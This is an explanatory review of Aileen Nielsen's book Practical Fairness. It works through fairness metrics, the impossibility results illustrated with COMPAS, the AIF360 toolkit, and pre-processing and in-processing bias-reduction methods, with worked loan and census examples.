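# Aileen Nielsen's Practical Fairness: fairness methods at each stage of building a machine learning model

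## The book, its idea of fairness and its metrics

*Practical Fairness: Achieving Fair and Secure Data Models* is a programming manual by Aileen Nielsen, a software engineer and lawyer. O'Reilly Media published it in December 2020. The book shows data scientists how to check whether a machine learning model treats groups of people unequally, and how to reduce the inequality with code. A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Banks, employers and courts use these predictions to help decide on mortgages, jobs and prison sentences. If the records reflect discrimination, a model can learn to repeat it even if nobody intended that.

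Nielsen had worked at corporate law firms, physics laboratories and New York startups, according to her biography for *How to be fair*, a tutorial she taught at a data conference in 2018. She was a fellow in law and technology at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, when she wrote the book. Harvard Law School's profile lists her as a visiting assistant professor for 2025–26, teaching privacy law and torts.

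### Aim and plan

By 2020 researchers had produced plenty of mathematics about fairness, and companies and universities had released a lot of free code, but Nielsen writes in the preface that beginners still had trouble using any of it. Her readers are working data scientists and engineers who worry about what their products do to people and don't know where to start. They are new only to fairness, and O'Reilly rates the book "intermediate to advanced" in its catalogue. Nielsen calls the book a practical manual and defines many ideas only as far as a programmer needs to act on them. All the code is in Python.

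The twelve chapters roughly follow the order in which a team builds a product. Chapters 1 and 2 discuss what fairness is and how to measure it, and chapter 3 covers the choice of data. The next three chapters each take one point at which a programmer can step in:

- Pre-processing changes the training data before anyone trains a model.
- In-processing changes the training procedure itself, so that the model learns to be fairer.
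- Post-processing changes the outputs of a model that already exists.

A team can use all three on the same model, as Nielsen pointed out in a May 2022 question-and-answer session on the website of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Chapters 7 and 8 cover auditing a finished model and explaining its decisions, chapters 9 and 10 cover privacy and security, chapter 11 covers product design and chapter 12 covers law.

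### Three questions and three kinds of fairness

Nielsen starts chapter 1 from three questions that every society has to answer: who gets what, how we decide who gets what, and who decides who decides. She calls the answers rules of allocation, rules of decision and rules of political authority, but offers no philosophical theory of fairness. She observes that software engineers seldom discuss these questions in team meetings, though their work answers some of them every day. An engineer who sets the cutoff score for a loan, for example, makes a rule of decision. Fairness metrics bear on the first two questions, but no formula covers the third, which is one reason this programming manual ends with a chapter on law.

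Nielsen also uses "fairness" more broadly than most researchers on the subject. In chapter 2 she asks what a team's targets are "with respect to equity, privacy, and security". Equity concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed among people. To explain it, she imagines a world where everyone has and deserves about the same, but immediately notes that real people would not make equally good use of equal schools and hospitals. Under privacy, the contents list includes membership attacks, in which an outsider works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The security chapter covers evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model, and poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts the training data.

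The three can conflict. Nielsen said in the 2022 session that she had seen papers in which training a model to resist attacks widened the gap in error rates between groups. The broad definition also covers work that seems unrelated to discrimination. One participant, who handled sensor data from the energy sector, asked whether fairness applied to it, and Nielsen replied that it did because energy use is sensitive private information. Still, equity gets most of the technical space in the book, and the metrics that follow all measure it.

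### Counting outcomes

Suppose a lender approves loans for 20 of 50 women and 40 of 50 men. Sex is the protected attribute here, a trait on which decisions should not discriminate, and approval is the favourable outcome. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), IBM's open-source toolkit of fairness metrics and bias-reduction algorithms, uses the terms "privileged" for the group that does better and "unprivileged" for the other. The men are the privileged group, with an approval rate of 0.8 against the women's 0.4.

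The mean difference is the unprivileged group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the privileged group's. If those rates are 0.4 and 0.8, the difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, where 0 would be parity. The disparate impact ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, where 1 would be parity. A data scientist can compute either metric on the training data, where it describes past decisions, or on a model's predictions. Reweighing, a pre-processing method, can bring the mean difference in the training data to 0 by giving some people's records more weight than others'.

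In 1978, US federal agencies used this ratio in guidelines on how employers select staff. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies would generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. If the hundred people had been job applicants, the ratio of 0.5 would have been well below this threshold. With 40 men chosen, the employer would have needed to choose 32 women to reach 0.8. The threshold was a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, and an employer below it could still defend a test by showing that it was related to the job.

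The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same lender. If it approved only 1 woman and 2 men, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the difference would shrink to −0.02. The ratio also depends on whether we count approvals or refusals. If the lender approved 48 women and 49 men, the approval ratio would be 0.98, which looks excellent, but the lender would be refusing women twice as often as men.

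A larger limitation is that neither number depends on whether the applicants would have repaid. Suppose that 20 of the 50 women and 40 of the 50 men would repay. A lender who could predict this perfectly would approve exactly those people, and the ratio of women's approval rate to men's would still be 0.5. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) accepts equal rates as a sensible goal in hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for groups to get places in equal proportion, but she finds the goal hard to justify when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

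### Counting errors

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two metrics that avoid this difficulty by comparing a model's decisions with actual outcomes. According to *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018), one motive was that a perfectly accurate model should be able to satisfy them even when the groups differ.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the model's approval rate among people who would repay. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, meaning equal approval rates among people who would default. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) defines equalized odds as the prediction being independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome. If A is the group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction, then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) must be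 the same for every group a. Equalized odds requires this for both y = 1 and y = 0, while equal opportunity requires it only for y = 1.

A model now decides on the hundred applicants. It again approves 20 women and 40 men, but makes some mistakes about which ones.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay | 20 | 40 |
| Approved | 20 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 16 | 32 |
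| True positive rate | 16/20 = 0.80 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 4/30 = 0.13 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 16/20 = 0.80 | 32/40 = 0.80 |

This model satisfies equal opportunity exactly, because a woman who would repay has the same chance of a loan as a man who would repay. It fails equalized odds by a wide margin, since it approves most of the men who would default and hardly any of the women who would. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* recommends equal opportunity, the weaker condition, for cases where the main concern is wrongly refusing people, and it is also easier to meet.

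Calibration applies to models that give a score instead of a yes or no. In every group, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% should have the predicted outcome. This is appealing because a score then means the same thing whoever receives it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, anyone who uses the scores has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group.

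The last row of the table is predictive parity, which resembles calibration but is a separate metric. A model satisfies it when a yes is equally reliable in each group. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail it. For example, suppose the cutoff is 50%, the women above it all score 60% and the men above it all score 90%. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 60% of the approved women and 90% of the approved men will repay.

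### Why the metrics conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating, and that Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to get a low-risk rating. These figures were correct. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Other critics of the analysis showed that the scores were calibrated.

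Chouldechova explained how that was possible with an equation that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the predicted outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that turn out correct. Predictive parity means equal PPV.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. It equals 1 minus the true positive rate.
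- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly marks as having it.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly marks pN × (1 − FNR) of them as positive. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, so the number of false positives is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives the FPR.

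Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups, so its positive predictions are equally reliable in both and it misses the same share of actual positives. If the base rate in the first group is 0.5, the FPR must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If the base rate in the second is 0.2, the FPR must be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. People in the first group who are actually negative are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, and no change to the model can alter that while the PPV, FNR and base rates stay the same. The same constraint forced the loan applicants' false positive rates of 0.13 and 0.80, given their base rates of 0.4 and 0.8.

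The lender can choose which equality to give up. It could meet equalized odds by switching to a model that, in both groups, approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. This model approves 22 women, of whom 16 would repay, and 34 men, of whom 32 would. Because 73% of the approved women would repay, compared with 94% of the approved men, the lender no longer has predictive parity. The disparate impact ratio is 0.65, still below four-fifths.

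In the Florida data that ProPublica analyzed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which widened the gap. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff she examined, so a stricter definition of "high risk" would not have equalized them.

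These errors harm people. For example, if a high-risk rating adds two years to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 0.20 in one group and 0.05 in another, people who would never have reoffended serve on average 0.3 years longer in the first group than in the second.

At about the same time, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

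If a model is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let p be the share of a group who have the outcome, a their average score, and b the average score of the rest of the group. Then p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which rearranges to b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a). If a and b are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which means the model never errs.

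Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can approximately satisfy all three conditions only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limits as an algorithm.

The theorems don't rule out any single metric, and the loan model in the table met both equal opportunity and predictive parity even though the groups had very different base rates. The theorems also take the base rates as given. In the criminal justice example of Kleinberg and colleagues, the outcome is future arrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If policing creates part of the recorded gap between groups, it also creates part of the conflict between the metrics.

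### Nielsen's answer

In Chapter 2, Nielsen warns that metrics are dangerous because people get what they measure, and she adds that no single metric can fully encompass or guarantee fairness. She also leaves open whether a target should be a number, since a deliberately vague target may keep a team striving to do better.

Nielsen went further in the 2022 session, when a participant asked whether 100% fairness was possible. She said that it was not, by any definition, because no metric will seem fair to everyone, nobody can guarantee that a model will be fair in every case, and in many realistic situations the plausible definitions cannot all hold at once. The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues support the last reason. The first is a claim about human disagreement and does not depend on those theorems.

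Nielsen advises choosing a metric to suit the domain by asking which mistakes are most worrying, how high the stakes are, and whether past discrimination justifies favouring measures that promote equality over merely formal equal treatment. A life-saving medical system and a shop that charges different customers different prices may need different metrics, so she sees no sense in asking whether a medical model is fairer than a credit model. Where the law already regulates a field, she wants algorithms to meet at least the standards that have applied there for decades. She would also prioritise fairness work in policing, healthcare and education over retail or games.

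This is sensible advice, but it does not settle hard cases. ProPublica and Northpointe could have agreed that the stakes were high and still disagreed about which mistakes to worry about. In the preface, Nielsen says her task is to increase fairness "in cases of obvious injustice", which she hopes is uncontroversial. But COMPAS is among the best-known cases in the field, and whether it was unjust depended on the choice of metric. Nielsen comes closer to admitting this in her 2022 answers, where she said that bias is found in models already in use either because nobody had checked them or because those who checked defined bias differently from those who found it.

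### AI Fairness 360

*AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced AIF360, says the toolkit is large because the right metric varies from case to case, so programmers need easy access to many of them. At launch, AIF360 had more than 71 metrics and 9 bias-reduction algorithms from 8 published papers. Most earlier open-source tools could detect bias but not reduce it.

The toolkit is built from a few kinds of object. One of them, the dataset object, holds people's features, outcomes and protected attributes together. To load a file, the programmer specifies which columns hold each of these, which value of the protected attribute marks the privileged group, and which outcome is favourable. The launch version came with interfaces to seven standard datasets, including the COMPAS records and a US census dataset on income.

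One metric class takes a single dataset and computes the mean difference (under the name "statistical parity difference") and the disparate impact ratio. Another takes two datasets, one with the true outcomes and one with a model's predictions, so it can compare errors. It computes the "equal opportunity difference", which is the gap in true positive rates, and the "average odds difference", which is the mean of that gap and the gap in false positive rates. For the loan model in the table, these are 0 and −0.33. The average odds difference can be 0 even when a model violates equalized odds in both rates, because a gap of +0.2 in one cancels a gap of −0.2 in the other.

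Algorithm objects cover pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Each takes in a dataset and returns a dataset, so a programmer can measure bias, apply a method and measure again with the same few commands. The commands follow those of scikit-learn, a Python library that most data scientists already know.

AIF360 fits the policy Nielsen sets out in the preface. She favoured code with an organisation behind it and a wide range of tools over smaller projects and projects that a few individuals maintain. She does not explain why, but the likely reason is that a manual becomes outdated when its software does, and a volunteer project can stop when one person changes jobs. She concedes that the policy meant leaving out some very interesting, high-quality work, and she describes the packages she chose as one set of tools, not necessarily the best.

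## Changing the data before training

### Fidelity and provenance

In chapter 3, Nielsen raises two concerns about any data set. The fidelity concern is whether the data are accurate. Her example is a college admissions algorithm built on records that mix up students' names and grades. The provenance concern is whether someone obtained the data fairly. She imagines a psychiatrist who sells the names of depressed patients to a marketing agency. Even if the list is accurate, she thinks a data scientist at the agency should not feel comfortable using it.

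Nielsen points out that most businesses already care about fidelity, because inaccurate data make bad products. They face no such commercial pressure over provenance, since the psychiatrist's list might work very well.

Some fidelity problems look like real differences between groups. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a survey in which each researcher visits hospitals in one region and records whether patients are anxious. If the researcher in Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, a model trained on the survey will learn that people in Eindhoven are more anxious.

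A data set can pass both tests and still record discrimination. For example, an employment bureau may have years of records on whom companies hired. If the companies favoured white men for senior posts, a model trained on these records will favour them too, even if every entry is true. Chapter 3 therefore also covers checking a data set for possible discrimination.

### The German credit check

The book's code for this check uses the German credit data, a standard set of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit. The code groups the customers by a column that combines sex with marital status and calculates each group's share of good outcomes. It then divides each share by the highest one, which gives the disparate impact ratio with the most successful group as the benchmark.

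A low ratio could have an innocent explanation, such as one group having less in savings. The second check therefore compares people in similar circumstances, using rules of the form "if B, then C". The confidence of a rule is the share of people with B who also have C. If A is a protected trait, B a circumstance and C a bad outcome, then

elift = confidence(A and B → C) / confidence(B → C)

*Lecture 3*, from a course at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, gives the example of a benefits office that refuses 25% of applicants in New York City but 75% of Black applicants there, so the elift is 3. The analyst chooses a threshold, α, and treats rules with an elift above α as discriminatory. In the book's code, A is being a divorced man, B is having unknown savings and C is a bad credit outcome.

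This ratio has a ceiling because the denominator includes the protected group. If the group makes up a share s of the people with B, elift cannot exceed 1/s. The lender in the 100-person example refused 60% of women and 40% of all applicants, so the elift for women is 1.5. Even if it refused every woman and no men, the elift would only be 2. The lecture's threshold of 3 therefore cannot detect discrimination against a group that makes up half the applicants. For very small groups, the ratio can be high by chance because a few decisions change it a lot.

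### Why intervene early

Nielsen gives several reasons to fix the data rather than the model. A careless colleague is less likely to build a discriminatory model from data that no longer contain discrimination. Some pre-processing methods are also easier to understand and inspect than methods that act during training. And a team can measure fairness twice, in the changed data and in the model's predictions.

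*AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020), a short guide to AIF360, also calls pre-processing the best time to act. But it warns that data can be biased in complex ways, so it is hard to produce a new data set that is both accurate and unbiased, and that training on anything but the raw data can violate antidiscrimination law in some cases.

### Suppression

The simplest method is to delete the protected column and train as usual. Nielsen treats it as the baseline for the other methods. Kamiran and Calders tested it on a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained the tree with and without the protected column and measured how far the privileged group's rate of favourable predictions exceeded the other group's.

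| Data | Gap with the column | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| US census income | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| US communities and crime | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% |

Suppression halved the gap in the Dutch data but hardly changed it in the other three sets, usually because other columns reveal the missing one. In the US census data, for example, the column for family relationship includes the value "husband". Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after US lenders' old practice of refusing mortgages in mostly minority neighbourhoods. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, had already found that removing every protected attribute is not enough when background knowledge is available.

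This can happen without any intent to discriminate. Mahoney and colleagues cite Amazon's same-day delivery service, which the company aimed at zip codes with many paying Prime members. Race played no part in the calculation, but in Atlanta, Chicago and four other cities, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service.

A stricter version of suppression also deletes the columns that correlate most with the protected one. Kamiran and Calders found that each further deletion typically lowered both the gap and the accuracy, because a column that reveals sex may also help predict income.

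### Relabelling

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes some of the recorded outcomes. They first train a model on the original data to score each person's chance of a favourable outcome. Next they take the highest-scoring people in the unprivileged group who got an unfavourable outcome and switch it to favourable. They switch the same number of favourable outcomes in the privileged group to unfavourable, starting with the lowest scores. The output is a data set of the same size, with the same total of favourable outcomes and no gap between the groups. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the number of switches in each is

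M = gap × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

For the lender, M = 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10. Relabeling ten refused women as approved and ten approved men as refused leaves 30 approvals in each group of 50.

A model that reproduced the new outcomes perfectly would be only 80% accurate against the original ones, because 20 of the 100 have changed. This may not be a real loss if the outcomes are a biased manager's decisions, since the changes may correct mistakes. But if the outcomes record who repaid a loan, relabelling puts false information into the data, which goes against Nielsen's fidelity test. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they still measure accuracy against the original labels to avoid guessing which ones are wrong.

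Fixing one gap can also widen another. Kamiran and Calders demonstrate the method on ten job applicants, five men and five women. M is 1, so they switch the outcomes of one woman and one man. The data list the woman's ethnicity as native and the man's as non-native. Before the switch, employers had accepted five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives. Afterwards, the data show no gap between men and women, but all six natives are marked as accepted and none of the non-natives are.

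Nielsen explains relabelling in the book, but the chapter's notebook has no code for it, probably because AIF360 does not include the method.

### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. The program needs only each person's group and outcome. It works out how common each combination would be if group and outcome were independent, and divides that by how common the combination really is:

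weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

In the lender's data, half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got a loan. If approval did not depend on sex, 30% of applicants (0.5 × 0.6) would be approved women. The real figure is 20%, so each approved woman gets a weight of 1.5 (0.3 / 0.2).

| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
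| Women, approved | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, refused | 30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, approved | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, refused | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 20 |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 30/50, or 60%. During training, an error about a refused man counts three times as much as an error about a refused woman.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders copy records from the combinations that are too rare and delete records from those that are too common. They can pick the records at random or, in a version called preferential sampling, pick borderline cases first. With a decision tree on the US census data, preferential sampling cut the gap in predictions from 16.48% to 3.32%, while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%. Reweighing kept accuracy high but removed less of the gap than preferential sampling or relabelling.

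Reweighing can become unstable when one combination is very rare. If the lender had refused only one man, his weight would be 15.5, and anything unusual about him would strongly affect the model. In its basic form, the method also handles only one two-valued attribute at a time. Kamiran and Calders note that Black women may do badly while white women do well, and weights for sex alone would not correct that.

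Like relabelling, it removes the whole gap, including any part with a legitimate explanation. For example, a car insurer that judges applicants by their past accidents might refuse more men than women because more men have had several. Kamiran and Calders consider that difference acceptable, but they leave separating such differences from discrimination to future work.

### The book's census experiment

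Nielsen tests these ideas in code on US census data, where the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000 and sex is the protected attribute. The code uses 70% of the records for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The model is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability. The features are race, sex, age in decades and years of education.

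The first model uses the raw data. To see how sex affects its predictions, the code changes the recorded sex of one woman in the test set to male and leaves her other data the same. According to a comment in the notebook, this raised her predicted chance of a high income by almost 10%. Nielsen says such a model looks unfair or illegal, though she doubts anyone would deploy it in a regulated field. The increase would be larger or smaller for other women, because in a logistic regression the same change in score moves a probability most when it starts near 50%.

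In the notebook, Nielsen notes that suppression reduced the mean difference and brought the disparate impact ratio closer to 1, and that the book does not adequately discuss this improvement. The result seems to contradict Kamiran and Calders, who found no benefit from suppression on census data. Suppression works better when the remaining columns reveal little about the protected attribute, which likely explains the difference. Kamiran and Calders kept columns such as family relationship, while Nielsen's code removed both race and sex and left the model with only age and education.

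Reweighing did slightly better than suppression on the disparate impact ratio, but the model still failed the four-fifths rule. Reweighing makes the gap in the training data exactly 0, but the model's yes-or-no predictions depend on who scores above 50%, and two groups with the same average score can have different shares above 50%. If every woman scored 30%, while half the men scored 60% and half scored 0%, both groups would average 30%, but the model would predict yes for half the men and none of the women.

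The code also compares the reweighed model with the raw one, and the main difference is in the weight on sex. Nielsen warns in a comment that this might not hold if other features correlated strongly with sex. The notebook measures only the rates of favourable predictions, so it does not show how much either method reduced accuracy.

### Learned fair representations

The next method replaces each person's features with a new description that should reveal as little as possible about their group. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) envisioned an impartial body, such as a regulator, producing the descriptions and companies then building whatever models they liked from them.

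The program needs everyone's features, groups and outcomes. It creates a small number of prototypes, which are imaginary people with their own values for each feature, and describes each real person by how closely they match each prototype. If d(x, v) measures the distance between person x and prototype v, the probability of a match with prototype k is

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

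The program then adjusts the prototypes to make this total as small as possible:

L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

- L_z measures unfairness. For each prototype, the program compares the average match probability in the two groups, and L_z is the sum of the absolute differences.
- L_x measures lost information. The program tries to rebuild each person's features as a weighted average of the prototypes, and L_x is the sum of the squared errors.
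- L_y measures prediction error. Each prototype has its own chance of a favourable outcome, and a person's prediction is the average of these chances, weighted by the match probabilities. L_y is the sum of −log(p), where p is the probability that the prediction gave to each person's real outcome.

A_z, A_x and A_y set how much each goal matters. Suppose there are two prototypes, with chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Someone who matches the first with probability 0.75 gets a prediction of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If L_z is 0, both groups have the same average probability of matching each prototype, so their average predictions are also equal.

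Zemel and colleagues tested the method on the German credit data, the US census data and data on 147,473 patients. It made the gap between the two groups' average predictions very small while keeping accuracy fairly high. In the census data, the groups' average probabilities of matching any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027. The researchers also used the census descriptions to predict age, a task they had not trained them for. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a model trained on the original features, and the gap was more than 97% smaller.

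The guarantee covers only average predictions, so a 50% cutoff can reopen the gap, as it can after reweighing. The weights are also hard to choose. If A_z is too high, the program can do well by giving everyone nearly the same description, which is fair but useless. The book's code keeps AIF360's defaults of five prototypes, with A_x set to 0.01, A_y to 1 and A_z to 50. The code also tests its final model on people's original features instead of the new descriptions, which Zemel and colleagues intended models to use, so this is not a full test of their method.

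Five prototypes are also a crude summary of a population, and Zemel and colleagues hoped for richer descriptions. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) developed one alternative, which trains a model against a second, opposing model. They matched different training goals to different fairness metrics, including equalized odds, and found that the choice of goal was crucial to the results.

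### Optimized pre-processing

The last method edits both features and outcomes, but limits how far it can change any one person's record. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, start from the joint distribution of the data, meaning how common each combination of group D, features X and outcome Y is. The program computes a table of probabilities for turning each kind of record into each other kind, and then draws a new record, X̂ and Ŷ, for every person. It chooses the table by solving this problem:

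minimise Δ(p(X̂, Ŷ), p(X, Y))

subject to |p(Ŷ = y | D = d) / p_T(y) − 1| ≤ ε for every group d and outcome y

and E[δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | D = d, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c for every kind of person

- Δ measures how much the data as a whole have changed.
- The first constraint keeps each group's outcome rates close to a target p_T, which can be the rate in the original data. For the lender, a target of 60% approvals and ε = 0.05 would force each group's approval rate to between 58% and 62%.
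- The second constraint limits the average distortion, δ, for each kind of person. Without it, the program could replace everyone's record with a random draw from the population. That would remove all discrimination and leave the overall data unchanged, but a person's own record would no longer matter.

The programmer has to decide how bad each change is. For the census data, Calmon and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for lowering someone's income and 2 for moving their age by a decade. They banned larger changes in age, any cut in education and any increase in education of more than a year. Raising someone's income had no penalty if their age stayed the same and their education rose by no more than a year. In the transformed data, more women had high incomes, especially educated older women, and slightly fewer men did.

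Nielsen's code uses similar penalties, with ε = 0.05. Mahoney and colleagues published results for the method with the same settings, but with race as the protected attribute. The mean difference in the training data shrank from −0.105 to −0.051. They call this very effective, but about half the gap remained, and they did not train a model afterward.

The second run uses a looser rule that also permits a one-year cut in education. The third run should have raised the permitted probability of each change, but the code passes in the original settings by mistake, so it repeats the first run. In the comments, Nielsen suggests accepting more distortion in low-stakes consumer decisions, or when the data are already noisy, but not in decisions about health.

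The changes can be large. Calmon and colleagues also transformed the COMPAS records, where the outcome is whether a defendant reoffended. The recorded rate fell from 59.3% to 40.4% for Black men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men, while the rates for women stayed the same. The program marked almost a third of the Black men who had reoffended as not having done so. It also draws the new records at random, so two people whose original records were identical can end up with different new ones.

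Sometimes no solution exists. With a distortion limit of 0.25 on the COMPAS data, Calmon and colleagues could not get ε below about 0.2. The method also needs enough people with each combination of attributes to estimate how common that combination is, and every added feature multiplies the number of combinations. Calmon and colleagues used only age and education as features in the census data, and they advise merging categories when there are many features and few people.

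The guarantee can also fail if the final model cannot use the protected attribute, and the law may forbid its use. Calmon and colleagues can restore the guarantee by requiring the new outcomes to depend only on the new features, but this makes the problem much harder to solve. They also intend the program to transform new applicants' records before the model processes them. Nielsen writes in a code comment that this step is not needed to get the benefits, but the proof does not cover a model used without it.

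## Changing the training or the outputs

### When the data are off limits

Pre-processing requires changing the data, and in chapter 5 Nielsen lists reasons why a team might be unable or unwilling to do so. A licence may restrict how the team stores or modifies the data. The organisation may disapprove of altering its baseline data sets, sometimes on principle. The data may be too large to transform with the computers available, or the team may want as few steps as possible between raw data and results. In these cases she recommends in-processing.

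In Chapter 6, Nielsen deals with a team that receives a finished model and may know nothing about how it works, a situation she considers realistic. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that many US states use. Its predictions can affect whether a defendant gets bail, how harsh a sentence is and whether a prisoner is eligible for parole. A court that buys such a tool cannot retrain it, but the court can change how it uses the scores to make decisions.

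### The prejudice remover

Training a model means searching for the weights that give the smallest total error. The prejudice remover, which Kamishima and three colleagues published in 2012, adds a penalty for predictions that reveal people's group:

total = prediction error + η × I(Ŷ; A)

I(Ŷ; A) = Σ P(ŷ, a) × log[P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) × P(a))]

I is the mutual information between the prediction Ŷ and the protected attribute A. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is 0 when the two are independent. For the lender who approved 20 of 50 women and 40 of 50 men, it is 0.086 (with natural logarithms). If the lender had approved 30 women and 30 men, it would be 0.

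The weight η (eta) sets how much the penalty matters. At AIF360's default of 1, the penalty would add 0.086 per person for the lender's decisions. At η = 50, it would add 4.3. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a prediction error of 0.69 per person and no penalty, so at η = 50 its total would be lower than the lender's even though its predictions are useless.

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) tried the method on US census data. The gap between men's and women's predicted incomes shrank, but mainly because the scores of both groups moved towards zero. The model came close to predicting that nobody earned over $50,000. CDEI thought the loss of accuracy was probably too large for practical use.

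### The book's medical experiment

The chapter 5 code uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health care use and costs. The model predicts whether a person will use a lot of care, meaning at least ten doctor's visits, hospital nights and similar events in a year. High use counts as the favourable outcome because a health care provider might offer extra help to the people the model flags. Race is the protected attribute, with non-Hispanic white people as the privileged group and everyone else as the unprivileged group.

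About 17% of respondents are high users, so a model that predicted low use for everyone would be about 83% accurate. The code therefore measures balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which would be 50% for that model. It also measures the disparate impact ratio.

The code runs the prejudice remover with η at 5, 50 and 20. For each value it tries ten cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.50 on the validation data, keeps the one with the best balanced accuracy and applies it to the test data. Choosing the cutoff for accuracy alone can reopen a gap that the penalty had closed. The code never sets η to 0, so it gives no baseline for measuring the penalty's effect.

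Another problem is that the survey measures how much care people used, which may differ from how much they needed. If one group has worse access to doctors, its members will see them less often when equally ill, and even a perfectly accurate model will offer them less help.

### Adversarial debiasing

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models at once. The predictor learns to predict the outcome, and the adversary learns to guess the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the adversary guesses well, the predictions reveal which group people belong to. Training therefore adjusts the predictor to make its own predictions accurate and the adversary's guesses poor.

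The adjustment uses gradients. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to a model's weights increase an error fastest, and ordinary training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Let L_P be the predictor's error and L_A the adversary's. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, a guide to an open-source fairness library, gives the formula that replaces the ordinary gradient for the predictor's weights W:

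∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

- ∇L_P is the ordinary gradient. Moving against it makes the predictions more accurate.
- The projection is the part of ∇L_P that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it stops the predictor from becoming more accurate in a way that also helps the adversary.
- The last term moves the weights in the direction that increases the adversary's error. A larger α makes this push stronger.

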